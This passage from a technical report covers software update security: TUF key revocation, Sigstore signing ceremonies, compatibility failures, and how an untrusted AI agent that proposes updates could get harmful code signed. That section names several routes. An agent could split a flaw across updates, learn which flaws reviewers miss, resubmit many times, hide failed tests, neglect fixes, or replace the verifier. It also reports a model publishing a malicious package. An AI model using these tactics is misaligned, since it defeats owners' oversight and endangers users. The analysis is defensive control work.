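The missing code for committing an update and returning to the previous version is small but hard to prove correct, because the power can fail after any write to flash. The proof has to cover a restart at every point, including a second restart during recovery from the first. Existing components are also hard to combine, since a ProVerif result about messages does not directly prove anything about C code. The RIOT bootloader and the DICE code are the easiest pair to join, because both are written in Low* and use the same compiler. A combined bootloader could choose a slot by version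 and authenticate its contents before starting it, but it would still need verified code for trial starts.

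## Replacing stolen keys and keeping the system running

A correct installer will still install anything signed with the trusted keys, so a publisher who discovers a theft has to make clients stop trusting the stolen keys. Samuel and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. In *implicit revocation*, clients reject signatures after their expiry date, so the publisher doesn't need to send a message. In *explicit revocation*, the publisher sends a signed statement that a key is no longer trusted. This takes effect sooner, but an attacker who controls a client's connection can block the statement, so an update system needs both methods.

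In TUF, the explicit statement is a new root file that no longer lists the stolen key.

### Recovery, case by case

| Keys stolen | Who signs the repair | How it reaches clients | What the thief may already have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, snapshot or both | Root key holders | Normal updates | Hidden new releases or, with both keys, served inconsistent sets |
| Fewer root or targets keys than the threshold | Root key holders | Normal updates | Nothing |
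| A threshold of targets keys | Root key holders, then the new targets key holders | Normal updates | Installed malware, if the other two roles also signed |
| A threshold of root keys | Nobody whom clients can tell from the thief | Another channel | Installed anything |

When someone steals a timestamp or snapshot key, the administrators must first find out how the thief got in, or the new key could be stolen the same way. They then create the new key on a clean machine, and the root key holders sign a root file that lists it in place of the old one. The administrators use the new key to sign new metadata. Clients fetch the root file first, so at their next update check they learn of the change and discard any falsely high version numbers the thief signed.

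If a role needs three signatures out of five and a thief has one or two of its keys, clients are in no danger yet. The root key holders should still replace the stolen keys promptly, because the thief needs only one or two more. Samuel and colleagues also recommend changing targets keys regularly, even without any sign of theft, so that a thief cannot collect enough of them over several years. If a developer's key is stolen, the role that delegated to the developer lists a new key in its own metadata, and the root key holders don't need to act.

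The theft of a full threshold of targets keys is harmless by itself, but where a job signs the snapshot and timestamp files automatically, the publisher should assume that clients have installed malware. The root keys are still safe, so the repair can use the normal channel:

1. The root key holders sign a root file with new targets, snapshot and timestamp keys.
2. The new targets key holders sign a clean list, which the administrators rebuild from an offline backup made before the theft.
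3. The publisher releases a higher version of every program that the thief altered. An updater that refuses downgrades would otherwise keep a malicious version 3.3 rather than return to a genuine 3.2.

The third step works only if the malware has not tampered with the updater. Samuel and colleagues point out that a later update can clean a machine if the operating system isolates the installed program from the updater. Malware with administrator rights can disable the updater or replace its root file.

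A thief who has a threshold of root keys can sign a new root file that lists only the thief's own keys. The publisher can sign a competing file with the same version number, but a client cannot tell which is genuine and accepts whichever arrives first. If it accepts the thief's file, it will reject every later root file from the publisher. The publisher therefore needs a channel that does not depend on the stolen keys, such as a new installer from its website, an update from the operating system's maker or a visit from a technician.

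Even with a trustworthy channel for replacing stolen keys, a publisher may be too late. The Update Framework's specification advises publishers to assume that the thief already controls the affected machines, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". Owners may have to erase their machines and reinstall everything.

A publisher that loses its root keys is in a better position than one whose root keys are stolen. The targets keys still work, and clients keep accepting updates until the root file expires. The publisher can use that time to ship a new updater version with a new root file built in.

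### How clients follow a change of root keys

A new root file needs enough signatures under both the old rules and the new ones. If root 1 requires two signatures and root 2 requires three, root 2 must carry at least two signatures from keys on root 1's list and at least three from keys on its own. The old signatures show that the previous key holders approved the change, and the new ones show that enough of the new holders can sign, so a publisher cannot hand control to keys that nobody has.

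A key listed in both the old and new root files counts towards both thresholds. If root 1 lists Ann, Ben and Cy with a threshold of two, and root 2 lists Ben, Cy, Dee, Eve and Fay with a threshold of three, then signatures from Ben, Cy and Dee are enough to approve root 2. If the lists had no key in common, root 2 would need five signatures.

A client that has been off for two years may still hold root 1 when the publisher has reached root 4. The client fetches root 2 and checks it against root 1, then checks root 3 against root 2 and root 4 against root 3. It cannot skip straight to root 4, because root 4 may have no signature from any key listed in root 1. The publisher must therefore keep every root file on the repository permanently.

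Old root keys also remain dangerous after they are replaced. The client checks the expiry date of only the last root file, so someone who obtains two of root 1's keys many years later could sign a false root 2. Any machine that still starts from root 1, including one set up from an old installation disk, would accept it if the attacker controlled its connection. Holders should destroy replaced root keys once the new root file is published and backed up.

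An attacker who controls a client's connection, or the repository itself, can delay a revocation by withholding the new root file. The delay has the same limits as a freeze attack. With the lifetimes used earlier, a stolen timestamp key stays useful for at most 7 days, but a thief who also has the snapshot and targets keys can install malware for up to 365 days, until the old root file expires. Clients that the attacker cannot cut off receive the new root file at their next check.

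This weakens the case for root files that last several years, which Samuel and colleagues considered reasonable for some projects. Some repositories use one online key for all three lower roles, as Repository Service for TUF does. If a thief steals that key and can also block its revocation, only the root file's expiry will stop the attack. These repositories should give their root files a short lifetime, even though the root key holders will have to sign more often.

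### Sigstore's signing ceremonies

Publishers often create and use root keys in a *signing ceremony*, a scripted event with witnesses who can check each step. Sigstore held its first in June 2021 and planned to stream it live. According to CNCF, the five key holders would create their keys on hardware devices during the broadcast and publish the public keys in a GitHub repository, where viewers could check them. All five would then sign the first root file. Later changes would need a majority of the holders, who planned to meet every four months.

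Sigstore's *root-signing*, the guide that accompanied these ceremonies, names each key holder and gives the serial number of each device. When it was written, four of the original five key holders, Bob Callaway, Dan Lorenc, Marina Moore and Santiago Torres-Arias, were still serving, and Joshua Lock had replaced Luke Hinds in July 2022. An elected conductor, who did not have to be a key holder, ran each ceremony in five rounds. Participants registered the keys, built the unsigned metadata, collected signatures on the root and targets files, had the online keys sign the snapshot and timestamp files, and published the result. When a ceremony produced invalid metadata, the organisers moved its files to a folder named "defunct".

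The project later switched to TUF-on-CI, a program that runs the process through GitHub. On Sigstore's test repository, a scheduled job opens a signing event when signatures are close to expiry. According to Sigstore's manual for key holders, each holder reads the proposed change, checks any altered files, and runs a program that signs with the hardware key and uploads the signature. Scheduled events happen two or three times a year, and holders must also be available for unexpected ones. Anyone going on a long trip has to take the hardware key along or warn the others. Sigstore also publishes a separate monitoring job that raises an alarm when the root or targets file is within 15 days of expiry.

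A flaw known as YSA-2024-03 allows an attacker to copy certain kinds of key from older YubiKeys. The developer jku, in *[root v12] yubikey updates*, judged that it affected some or all of Sigstore's key holders but was not urgent, because the attacker would need the device itself, its PIN and specialised equipment. Newer devices would solve the problem, but TUF-on-CI might not have been able to replace a full threshold of keys at once, since the same people would have to sign with both their old and new keys. Replacing all five keys together would take three old signatures and three new ones. If the holders replaced no more than two keys at a time, the three unchanged keys could meet both the old and new thresholds, and replacing all five would take three signing events.

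### When a new root file breaks old clients

The most disruptive failures did not involve stolen keys. In 2022 a VMware product, Tanzu Application Platform 1.3.0, failed to install because its copy of the go-tuf library could not read the keys in Sigstore's root file. Broadcom's *Installation of policy controller fails with error "Failed to initialize TUF client"* attributes the failure to an incompatible change in go-tuf. Until a fix arrived, customers could leave out the component that checked signatures or run their own copy of Sigstore.

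A larger failure followed in March 2024. Sigstore moved its root file to the latest TUF format, which described some keys differently. It said it would publish the new file within a week, and warned that the file would break versions of its signing program, Cosign, older than 2.2.0. Version 2.2.0 had been available since August 2023, but other projects had built older versions into their own tools.

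One of these was a tool from SLSA, a project for recording how software was built. The tool's latest release contained Cosign 2.0.2. Users reported in SLSA's *"Generate builder" and "Run sigstore/cosign-installer" steps failing with error updating to TUF* that builds which had worked hours earlier were failing, and one said this was delaying a release. The SLSA developers fixed the tool in version 1.10.0. In the meantime, the developers of aqua, a program that installs command-line tools, turned off its signature checks and suggested that users do the same.

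Another developer had built SLSA's verifier into an application's updater. Installed copies could no longer verify new releases, even one with a repaired verifier, so they could not update themselves. The maintainers replied that they did not expect such breakages often and would give clients a long time to migrate if one happened.

Because TUF clients follow a chain of root files, a client that cannot read root 9 will never reach root 10, even if root 10 returns to the old format. A publisher who wants to change the format should first release clients that can read it, wait until nearly everyone has them, and test the new file against the oldest client still in use. Sigstore's developers had found in testing that the TUF client tough could not read the new key type. They disabled that test until tough could support it, and the announcement warned people using the Rust client that depended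 on tough.

The same incident raised the question of how to keep old signatures valid. If Sigstore revoked a stolen key outright, every genuine signature made with it before the theft would become invalid too. A Sigstore maintainer explained in the SLSA discussion that Sigstore's list of trusted keys now gives each key a validity period. After a theft, Sigstore can end the stolen key's period at the time of the break-in, and clients will still accept earlier signatures. For this to work, Sigstore must know roughly when the break-in happened. At the time of the discussion, Cosign did not yet read the new list.

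### Who uses TUF

Most people probably encounter TUF through Sigstore. According to Sigstore, the macOS package manager Homebrew adopted its signed build records in May 2024. PyPI followed in November 2024, Maven Central, the main Java repository, in January 2025, and NVIDIA's model catalogue in July 2025. Software that checks these records normally uses TUF to get Sigstore's keys, usually without the user knowing.

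PyPI has been slower to use TUF for its own packages, although Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for it in 2010. PEP 458, a proposal the Python community accepted in 2020, would have PyPI sign metadata for every package with online keys, without any work from developers. This would protect users from a malicious mirror or a break-in at the network that distributes PyPI's files, but an intruder who could use the online keys could still sign malware. The proposal does not appear to have gone into production.

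PyPI's Sigstore records show which build process produced a file, and developers sign them with an existing login instead of looking after a key. This is a large practical advantage on PyPI, where the Diplomat study found that only 4% of projects listed a signature. However, these records do not stop rollback or freeze attacks, because an old release has a genuine record too.

Companies also run private repositories. Thomson Reuters still had one in June 2026. *Sigstore in an Isolated Environment* (Petrov, 2026) describes using Repository Service for TUF to deliver Sigstore's settings to machines cut off from the internet. Petrov ran into compatibility problems with Kyverno, a program that checks containers before a cluster of servers runs them, and prepared a change to Kyverno as a result.

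### The end of Docker Content Trust

Docker Content Trust was once the best-known use of TUF. Docker packages software as images, which users download ("pull") from registries such as Docker Hub. Content Trust let publishers sign an image's tag, and a program called Notary stored the TUF metadata. Users had to turn Content Trust on. According to Docker's documentation, those who did not could pull both signed and unsigned images.

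Microsoft began withdrawing support for Docker Content Trust from its Azure registry on 31 March 2025 and will remove it on 31 March 2028, saying that Content Trust no longer meets modern requirements. On 29 July 2025 Docker announced that it would also retire Content Trust, starting with Docker Official Images, the set of images it curates. Fewer than 0.05% of pulls from Docker Hub used Content Trust.

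The oldest signing certificates began to expire on 8 August 2025. Docker's client never refreshed stored certificates, which Docker said made replacing them impractical. Pulls of official images would therefore start to fail, but only for users who had turned verification on, and Docker told them to turn it off. By 26 September, the Notary service on Docker Hub was failing in most cases, according to van Stijn's *trust*, a change to Docker's command-line program.

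The retirement began in 2025 but is not yet complete. On 16 June 2026 Docker announced that it would end the whole service, saying that nobody maintained the original Notary code any longer and that newer signing tools had become standard. It scheduled temporary shutdowns for July and August and the final one for 8 December 2026. Docker directs users to Cosign and Notation, another signing tool.

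The usage figure is little evidence of whether TUF's protections work, since most users never chose them. The feature was off by default and its failures appeared only to people who turned it on, so it was unlikely to spread. The certificate problem is more instructive, because TUF's chain of root files is meant to allow keys to be replaced without manual work on each client. Docker's client kept the certificates but had no practical way to renew them.

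### Is it too costly to run?

Critics of TUF complain that it is too much work to operate because it has several roles and offline keys, key holders must be reachable, and all updates stop if someone forgets to sign certain files. Samuel and colleagues anticipated part of this complaint in 2010, writing that a small organisation can start with the modest key counts described earlier, such as 2-of-2 for the root and targets roles.

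Signing takes little work. Sigstore has two or three scheduled signing events a year, and each needs at least three signatures, so six to nine key-holder signatures a year are enough for an infrastructure that several large repositories rely on. At Thomson Reuters, one person has to renew the root and targets files about once a year if nothing changes. Programs such as TUF-on-CI now handle reminders, online signing and publishing.

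Running a service around the metadata takes more work. Sigstore's public service relies on staff from Chainguard, GitHub, Google, Red Hat and Stacklok, who take turns responding to failures. Most of their effort goes into issuing and recording signatures, so it is a poor measure of TUF's burden. Compatibility problems are a better measure. The failures of 2022 and 2024 interrupted work at organisations that had never signed a root file, and some of them responded by turning verification off.

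Defenders of requiring several signers can cite a flaw disclosed in January 2026. An older TUF client in Sigstore's shared library did not check where it saved downloaded files, so a malicious repository could overwrite other files on the user's machine. Red Hat (2026) reports that users of the public Sigstore service were unaffected because several trusted people must approve its metadata. A private repository with one signer would not have had that protection.

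A small publisher with one product and one administrator will get less from TUF than its design suggests, because the same person tends to hold all the keys. It still gains expiry dates, version checks and a way to replace online keys, and maintaining these takes perhaps a few hours a year once the tooling is in place. Publishers that cannot find independent key holders may do better to distribute their software through a larger repository that has them.

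## Which guarantees hold when an untrusted component proposes the updates

TUF and Uptane protect clients from people who steal keys or tamper with downloads. Both assume that the publisher produces its software securely, an assumption that is harder to justify when the program that writes the updates is not fully trusted.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. Because the company does not fully trust the agent, it runs the agent behind a *trusted layer*, the part of the system that safety depends on. This layer includes a sandbox that restricts the agent's actions, a log of those actions, and the program that verifies updates. The agent finds a way to make the sandbox faster and submits a change. It is an *untrusted proposer*, a component that writes candidate updates without anyone relying on its competence or aims. The change has to pass an *acceptance check*, which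 may be a test, a proof or a review, before the key holders sign it.

### How much code AI systems already write

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that the company's filing for a stock market listing puts the share above 90% for September 2026. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) covers the share of research and development that Claude "leads" rather than merely assists.

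These figures come from a company that sells Claude as a programming tool. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code is deployed without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledges there that nobody outside the company has verified several of its internal measurements. The percentages cover the whole codebase, so they do not show Claude's share of the code that guards other systems.

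According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of its most advanced models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

The volume of code makes that oversight harder. According to the filing, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If reviewing code took each engineer half an hour a day in 2024, reading 45 times as much with the same care would take more than 22 hours a day. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate productivity, and some of the extra code may need little attention. But it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

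The risk extends beyond careless code. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had published a malicious software package during a security test.

### No stolen key required

In their 2010 threat model, Samuel and colleagues treated an attacker who could get arbitrary files signed as holding the key, and they assumed that the publisher's internal processes were secure. An untrusted proposer works inside those processes. If its bad update passes the acceptance check, the key holders sign it, so the proposer doesn't need to steal a key.

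How much power an agent gains by proposing updates depends on how they are checked before signing. If an automated job signs whatever the agent submits, the agent in effect holds the targets keys. In that case, if the repository also signs snapshot and timestamp files automatically, the agent can deliver any software. If people review the updates and reject most bad ones, the agent can get signatures only for the bad ones they miss.

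People have exploited the same weakness. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) cites the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools for Linux, as a case in which signed packages were unsafe because someone had manipulated the holder of the signing key.

Uptane also leaves the production of software out of scope, and the 2016 paper by Kuppusamy and colleagues excludes attacks that exploit programming errors in an ECU's software. An untrusted proposer could add such an error on purpose. For example, a missing length check in a network routine looks like an ordinary mistake, but an attacker who knows about it could use it months later to take over the device.

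The threat models of TUF and Uptane exclude this case, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from how the two designs work. The recommendations in the rest of this section are also inferences unless a named source makes them.

| Guarantee | Verdict with an untrusted proposer | Condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clients install exactly the files that the key holders approved | Holds | The proposer must not be able to reach the keys, the build machine or the verifier |
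| Files come from the same repository state | Holds | Nobody may have reviewed the combination |
| A role can approve only its own files | Holds for file names | Does not limit what a file does once installed |
| Several key holders must sign | Still stops key thieves, but weaker against bad proposals | All the holders may miss the same flaw |
| Clients detect that someone is hiding updates | Holds for published updates | Does not reveal a fix that nobody proposed |
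| Clients refuse older versions | Holds, but can work against the owner | Can lock in a bad update |
| The software is correct and safe | Never guaranteed | Depends on the acceptance check |

### Integrity, consistent sets and file limits

Targets metadata contains a hash of every file, so the agent cannot alter an update after the key holders have signed it. This holds however capable the agent is, as long as it cannot use the keys or change the program that checks signatures. Owners have to set these limits deliberately, because an agent that maintains software often has broad access. If it can edit the script that a signing job runs, it can get its own files signed without seeing the key.

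Reviewers also have to make sure they sign what they reviewed. They usually read source code, but clients install a compiled program. An agent that controls the build machine could show them harmless source code and give them a program built from something else to sign. The in-toto framework, which Uptane's deployment guide describes, reduces this risk. The owner signs a policy that lists the production steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files involved, and a verifier compares these records with the policy. The monitoring software company Datadog has used in-toto with TUF.

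With such records, an agent could not skip the review or swap the file afterwards. But the records do not measure how careful the review was, and they do not cover code that a program downloads by itself after installation. Reviewers should therefore treat any new ability to fetch and run code as a change to the update system.

The snapshot role still prevents a network attacker from mixing files from different dates, but it shows only that a combination existed on the repository. If a job signs snapshots automatically, the repository may publish combinations that no person has examined. An agent could use this to split a harmful change into two updates. The first lets the sandbox read a list of exempt programs from a settings file, and the second, weeks later, lets ordinary programs write to that file. Each update looks reasonable alone, so reviewers need to examine the whole system as it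 would be after the update.

A delegation that covers only `plugins/*` stops the agent's role from approving files under `sandbox/*`. The Update Framework's specification calls the files "opaque to the framework", so the delegation restricts their names but not their behaviour. A plugin that runs with administrator rights can still overwrite the sandbox directly. Path limits are therefore useful only if the operating system also isolates the programs from each other.

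Where it does, a publisher can match the strictness of the check to the possible damage. It might let a job sign the agent's changes to documentation, require one reviewer for the main application, and require several for the sandbox and the updater. Uptane's Standard also allows a *multi-role delegation*, in which several roles must sign the same metadata for an image. A publisher could use this to require both a security team and an operations team to approve every change to the sandbox.

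### Thresholds and independent judgement

A 3-of-5 signing threshold stops a thief with two keys, regardless of who proposes the updates. It stops a bad proposal only if the key holders review it themselves, which TUF does not require. They can confirm everything in the metadata they sign without reviewing the contents of the file it describes. If one holder reads the code and two others rely on that opinion, only one person has reviewed the update, even though three have signed it.

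Even when every key holder reads the code, they may miss the same bad updates. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of bad updates will both miss 1% of them if their misses are independent, and more if they tend to miss the same ones.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are cases that fool both. These shared cases make up 5% of all bad updates. Each reviewer misses another 5%, spread randomly over the remaining 95%. The chance that both miss an update for these separate reasons is 0.95 × (5/95)², or about 0.26%. Adding the shared 5% gives about 5.3%, about five times the figure for independent reviewers.

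The table extends the calculation to larger groups. In the last column, the shared cases fool every reviewer.

| Approvals required | Bad updates that pass, independent misses | Bad updates that pass, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |

Adding similar reviewers cannot bring the rate below 5%, just as adding keys could not remove the risk of a single event that exposes them all. The table also shows a drawback of spare key holders. Under 2-of-3, the publisher can lose a key and still sign, but a bad update gets signed if any two of the three holders miss the flaw. TUF counts approvals and cannot record objections, so a holder who spots the flaw cannot stop the other two from signing. Publishers can fix this by adding their own rule that any holder's objection stops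 the signing until it is resolved.

Independence is most in question when the reviewer is an AI. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the result is a rough measure of how much a second, different reviewer adds. If engineers miss 10% of bad changes and the tool catches a third of those, together they miss about 6.7%.

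That estimate may be too optimistic for an untrusted proposer. The bugs were accidents in code that Anthropic says its engineers wrote. When Claude both writes and reviews the code, it may have the same blind spots in both roles. If the model has harmful aims, a copy reviewing its code may share them.

Reviewers can be more independent if they work differently, such as a person, a model from another developer and a program that checks a mathematical proof. Human reviewers should read the change before the agent's explanation, because a persuasive explanation could mislead all of them in the same way. The 50% overlap in the example is an assumption. Publishers can estimate their own figure by planting known flaws in test proposals and counting how often reviewers miss the same ones.

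The 10% miss rate is for bad updates in general, but an agent can deliberately look for flaws its reviewers will miss and submit only updates with those flaws. If it learns which cases make up the shared 5%, nearly every bad update it submits will pass, however many reviewers there are.

### Repeated attempts

An untrusted proposer can improve its odds of getting a bad update accepted by submitting more proposals, whereas a thief who lacks enough keys cannot. If each bad proposal independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each has a 5.3% chance, the figure is above 99%.

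To keep the risk of any bad update passing below 1% over 100 attempts, each bad proposal must have no more than about a 0.01% chance of passing. Four independent reviewers who each miss 10% of bad updates would achieve this. But no number of reviewers would be enough if 5% of bad updates fool them all.

How quickly an agent reaches 100 attempts depends on how much it writes. If one change in 500 is bad, an agent that submits 50 changes a day makes 100 bad proposals in 1,000 days, and one that submits 500 a day does so in 100 days. Output on this scale already exists. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, which presents the work as a success. The engineer who oversaw it estimated that a person would have needed four years. If eight of those fixes had been harmful and a single reviewer missed 10% of bad changes, the chance that at least one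 got through would have been 57%.

These figures apply when the owner lets the agent keep trying. At 1% risk per attempt, the total risk stays at 1% if the owner suspends the agent after catching its first bad proposal, and rises to about 10% if the owner waits until the tenth. But reviewers reject changes from any programmer for ordinary mistakes, and an owner who suspended the agent after every rejection would get little work from it. Reviewers should instead record why they rejected each change, and investigate any that would have weakened the trusted layer, even if it looks like an accident.

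An agent that can run the acceptance tests itself may also discard every version that fails and submit only one that passes, so the owner never sees the failed attempts. Owners can log every test run, or keep some tests where the agent cannot run them. Detailed reasons for a rejection help an honest agent improve, but they also help a dishonest one find what reviewers overlook.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The 63% is too high if the component resubmits the same change to the same reviewers, and too low if it learns from rejections. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that owners need to know the number of attempts as well as the quality of the reviewers.

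### Fixes that nobody proposes

Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can hide a released update, but they don't help if the update doesn't exist. Suppose someone reports a flaw in the sandbox and the owner asks the agent to fix it, but the agent works on other things. The repository keeps publishing fresh timestamp files, and each client's update check correctly shows that it has the latest version. The clients stay exposed at least until the owner notices that the flaw hasn't been fixed.

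The owner therefore needs to record known flaws in a list that the agent cannot edit. Each flaw needs a deadline and a person or another agent who can write the fix if the deadline passes. Targets key holders could check this list whenever they renew expiring metadata, so that their signatures would also confirm that someone had looked for overdue fixes.

### When the newest version is the attack

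Anti-rollback counters rely on newer versions being safer than older ones. Samuel and colleagues make a similar assumption when they define a successful attack as one that leaves the client with anything other than the latest version. When an untrusted component proposes the updates, the latest version may be the harmful one.

Suppose the agent's version 9 contains a hidden flaw, which the owner discovers a month after the devices have raised their counters. The owner has to reissue the safe version 8 as version 10 while the flawed version keeps running. An agent that can choose the counter value can also carry out a fast-forward attack by setting it to the maximum.

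The agent should therefore have no control over the counter. People should set its value and raise it by at most one step per release. It is more important here to wait a few weeks before raising it and to prepare a copy of the old release with a higher number, as described earlier, because an update can start successfully and still contain a hidden flaw.

Revoking keys does not help, because nobody has stolen any. The owner has to withdraw the bad version and then decide what to do about the agent's earlier updates, which may contain flaws that reviewers also missed. If the agent wrote 90% of the code, the owner cannot simply remove all its work. Signed records of who wrote and reviewed each change at least let the owner start with the changes that affect the trusted layer and had the weakest reviews.

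### Letting the agent choose only among approved versions

Letting the agent choose updates but not write them reduces its power. Uptane's Director works this way for full-verification ECUs, which accept only images approved with offline keys. A company could give an agent the same role, choosing which approved version each of its servers runs.

Uptane's designers planned for an attacker taking over the Director, so their analysis is a useful guide to what a badly behaved agent could do. The agent could not install its own software, but it could still choose an old version with a known flaw, combine incompatible versions, or leave a server without an important fix. Each of these needs a separate limit.

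A release counter stops the agent from rolling a server back to an earlier version. Uptane's deployment guide advises carmakers to remove obsolete images from the Image repository's metadata and to give that metadata a shorter lifetime, so that old lists expire sooner. However, if a computer running image A must install B before C, removing B prevents it from updating to C. Shorter lifetimes also mean that people must sign the metadata more often.

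The offline signers should list the hardware type for each image, and the server should check it, to prevent devices from installing images meant for other hardware. The guide compares this attack to making a Linksys router install software for a Netgear router. Serial numbers in the Director's instructions do not prevent it, because whoever controls the Director writes those instructions.

By default, only the Director checks whether images work together, so an attacker who takes it over can ignore the compatibility rules. The guide also allows putting the rules in the Image repository's metadata and having ECUs check them. Finding a compatible set among many versions can take a lot of computation, but checking a proposed set takes much less. If an untrusted agent proposes the updates, the owner should have the ECUs check the rules this way.

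Limiting the number of approved versions makes it practical to test every combination. If an untrusted agent proposes updates for ten components with five approved versions each, it can choose from 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. With two versions each, it can choose from 1,024, which the owner could test automatically. The safest option is to approve complete sets of versions and let the agent pick one, although it can then adapt less to each server.

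The agent could keep a server on a flawed version by listing no updates, as an intruder on the Director could. The server should therefore itself check the approved list and alert a person if a newer version has been available for more than, say, a week. Uptane sends reports of installed software to the Director, which is the untrusted component here, so the owner should also send a copy to a monitor that the agent cannot control.

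Settings can defeat all these limits. Uptane's guide describes "dynamic directions", such as an option that turns on a feature in one car, which the Director can send without approval from the Image repository. The guide warns that a compromised Director could use them to misconfigure ECUs. An agent with this power could leave an approved sandbox installed but switch off its logging. The guide recommends storing directions for security-critical ECUs on the Image repository, though this reduces flexibility. An owner should treat any setting that affects the trusted layer as an update that needs offline approval.

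The design works well for an agent that operates servers, but it does not solve the problem of an agent that writes software, because someone still has to judge the versions on the approved list. An agent that both writes the versions and chooses among them could get two harmless-looking versions approved months apart, then install them together to create a flaw. Uptane's threat model assumes that an attacker does not control both repositories, but this agent would influence the contents of both, even without the Image repository's keys. Giving the two jobs to different agents helps only if they do not cooperate or make the same mistakes.

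### When the update replaces the verifier

Repairing a machine with a later update depends on the updater being isolated from the installed program. For example, if the agent's bad update affects a text editor that cannot change the updater, the owner can sign a repaired version, which the updater then verifies and installs.

Suppose the agent proposes a new version of the updater that accepts signatures from one extra key, and the reviewers miss the change. The old updater checks the new version correctly, finds valid signatures and installs it. From then on, the new code determines which signatures are valid, and thresholds, version checks and expiry dates apply only if that code enforces them. The owner can sign a repair, but the new updater can discard it and report that the installation succeeded.

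Recovery depends on isolating the verifier. An approved update to the verifier removes that isolation, even if the operating system keeps every other program away from the verifier, because the update goes through the one channel permitted to change it.

Requiring only an ordinary file's signatures for a new updater gives the people who approve updater releases as much power as the root key holders. Replacing the root keys normally requires a threshold of root signatures, but the updater contains the code that enforces this rule, and often a root file as well. A publisher could protect its root keys with a 3-of-5 threshold and still lose control of its clients through one updater release signed with a single targets key.

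The updater's files should therefore have their own role, with rules at least as strict as those for root. The top-level targets keys need the same protection, because they can still approve any file. Publishers can keep those keys in storage by delegating routine releases to other roles.

When Sigstore's new root file broke an application's built-in verifier in 2024, the installed copies could not accept a repaired one. An AI system that introduced a similar bug by accident would leave the owner with the same problem.

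How much the owner can recover depends on where the verifier is.

| Location of the verifier | After a bad application update | After a bad verifier update |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the application | No reliable remote repair | No reliable remote repair |
| In a separate program that the application cannot change | Repair through a normal update | No reliable remote repair |
| In a separate program, with a recovery program in read-only memory | Repair through a normal update | The recovery program can install a good verifier, if something starts it |

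In the 2016 Uptane design, a small bootloader verifies each ECU's application image before running it, and the carmaker installs the bootloader when it builds the car. This matches the second row, provided the application cannot write to the bootloader's memory. According to Uptane's deployment guide, a carmaker can keep Uptane's code and data in a hardware security module, a protected chip, to stop others from replacing the root of trust.

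Recovery in the third row needs a trigger that the bad verifier cannot suppress. That verifier may report that everything is normal, and in a two-slot installation the new version itself runs the health checks that decide whether the device keeps it. A button on the device works if someone is there to press it. For remote machines, a hardware timer could start the recovery program unless the owner's server regularly sends a signed message. Remote attestation can identify which devices run a particular version, but it raises no alarm while the owner still believes that version is good.

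The anti-rollback counter can block this route too, unless the owner has reissued the last good verifier with a higher number. The agent must also be unable to change the recovery program, even through updates. The owner cannot easily correct that program later, so it should be small enough for people to check completely before the device ships.

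## Checking the content of proposed updates, and updating the checker

An owner may be unable to repair a bad verifier remotely, so the most important check comes before signing. The publisher needs to require key holders to sign only updates whose content has passed a check.

### From proposal to release

Suppose the agent has rewritten part of the sandbox to make it faster. The work should go in this order:

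1. The agent submits source code. It cannot submit a compiled program.
2. Several machines outside the agent's control compile the source separately and compare the hashes of the results.
3. A checker examines the compiled program and signs a record of the program's hash, the version of the acceptance rules and the verdict.
4. The key holders' signing program looks for a favourable record with the same hash, and refuses to sign without one.
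5. The publisher releases the update to a few machines first, then to the rest.

The check comes after the build and before the signature. Someone could still alter a program that was checked before the build, and if the metadata were signed before the check, clients could accept it until it expired, even if the program then failed.

The fourth step is weak if a key holder can sign with some other program. Clients can enforce the checker's verdict if they also require its signature. Uptane's multi-role delegation allows this, with the checker as one role and the key holders as another. The checker's key has to be online, but a thief who stole only that key could not approve an update.

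Releasing an update in stages catches some faults that the checker misses. If 100,000 machines run the sandbox and 1,000 of them get the update first, a fault that affects one machine in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing in that first group. Waiting longer will not reveal a flaw that the agent designed to stay hidden.

### Independent witnesses

*CHAINIAC* (2017), by Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, describes an update system in which independent servers check each release before signing it together. Some servers, called witnesses, check that the release meets the project's policy, for example that enough developers have approved it. Others compile the source and compare the result with the program the developers want to publish. Each release also goes into a public log, so an attacker cannot show a special version to one victim.

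In tests with Debian packages, the process took about five minutes per release on average, and about 20 seconds for the record that ties the versions of all packages together. On data from PyPI, clients used about a fifth of the bandwidth they would have needed to verify every update themselves, with comparable security. This is fast enough for a project with a few releases a day. If an agent submitted 500 changes a day and each became a release, the process would take almost 42 hours, so the servers would have to handle releases in parallel or group the changes.

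The method needs *reproducible builds*, in which the same source always compiles to the same bytes. The method establishes that a program was built from the published source under the agreed procedure, but if the agent hid a flaw in that source, every server would build the flawed program and sign it.

### Proofs that the author supplies

A proof can establish something about the code itself, even if the code and the proof both come from someone untrustworthy. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes *proof-carrying code*, a method meant to let an operating system's kernel run a stranger's program inside its own memory without slowing the program down. The host first publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what programs may do. The program's author then sends machine code with a proof that the code obeys the policy, and the host checks the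 proof before running the code.

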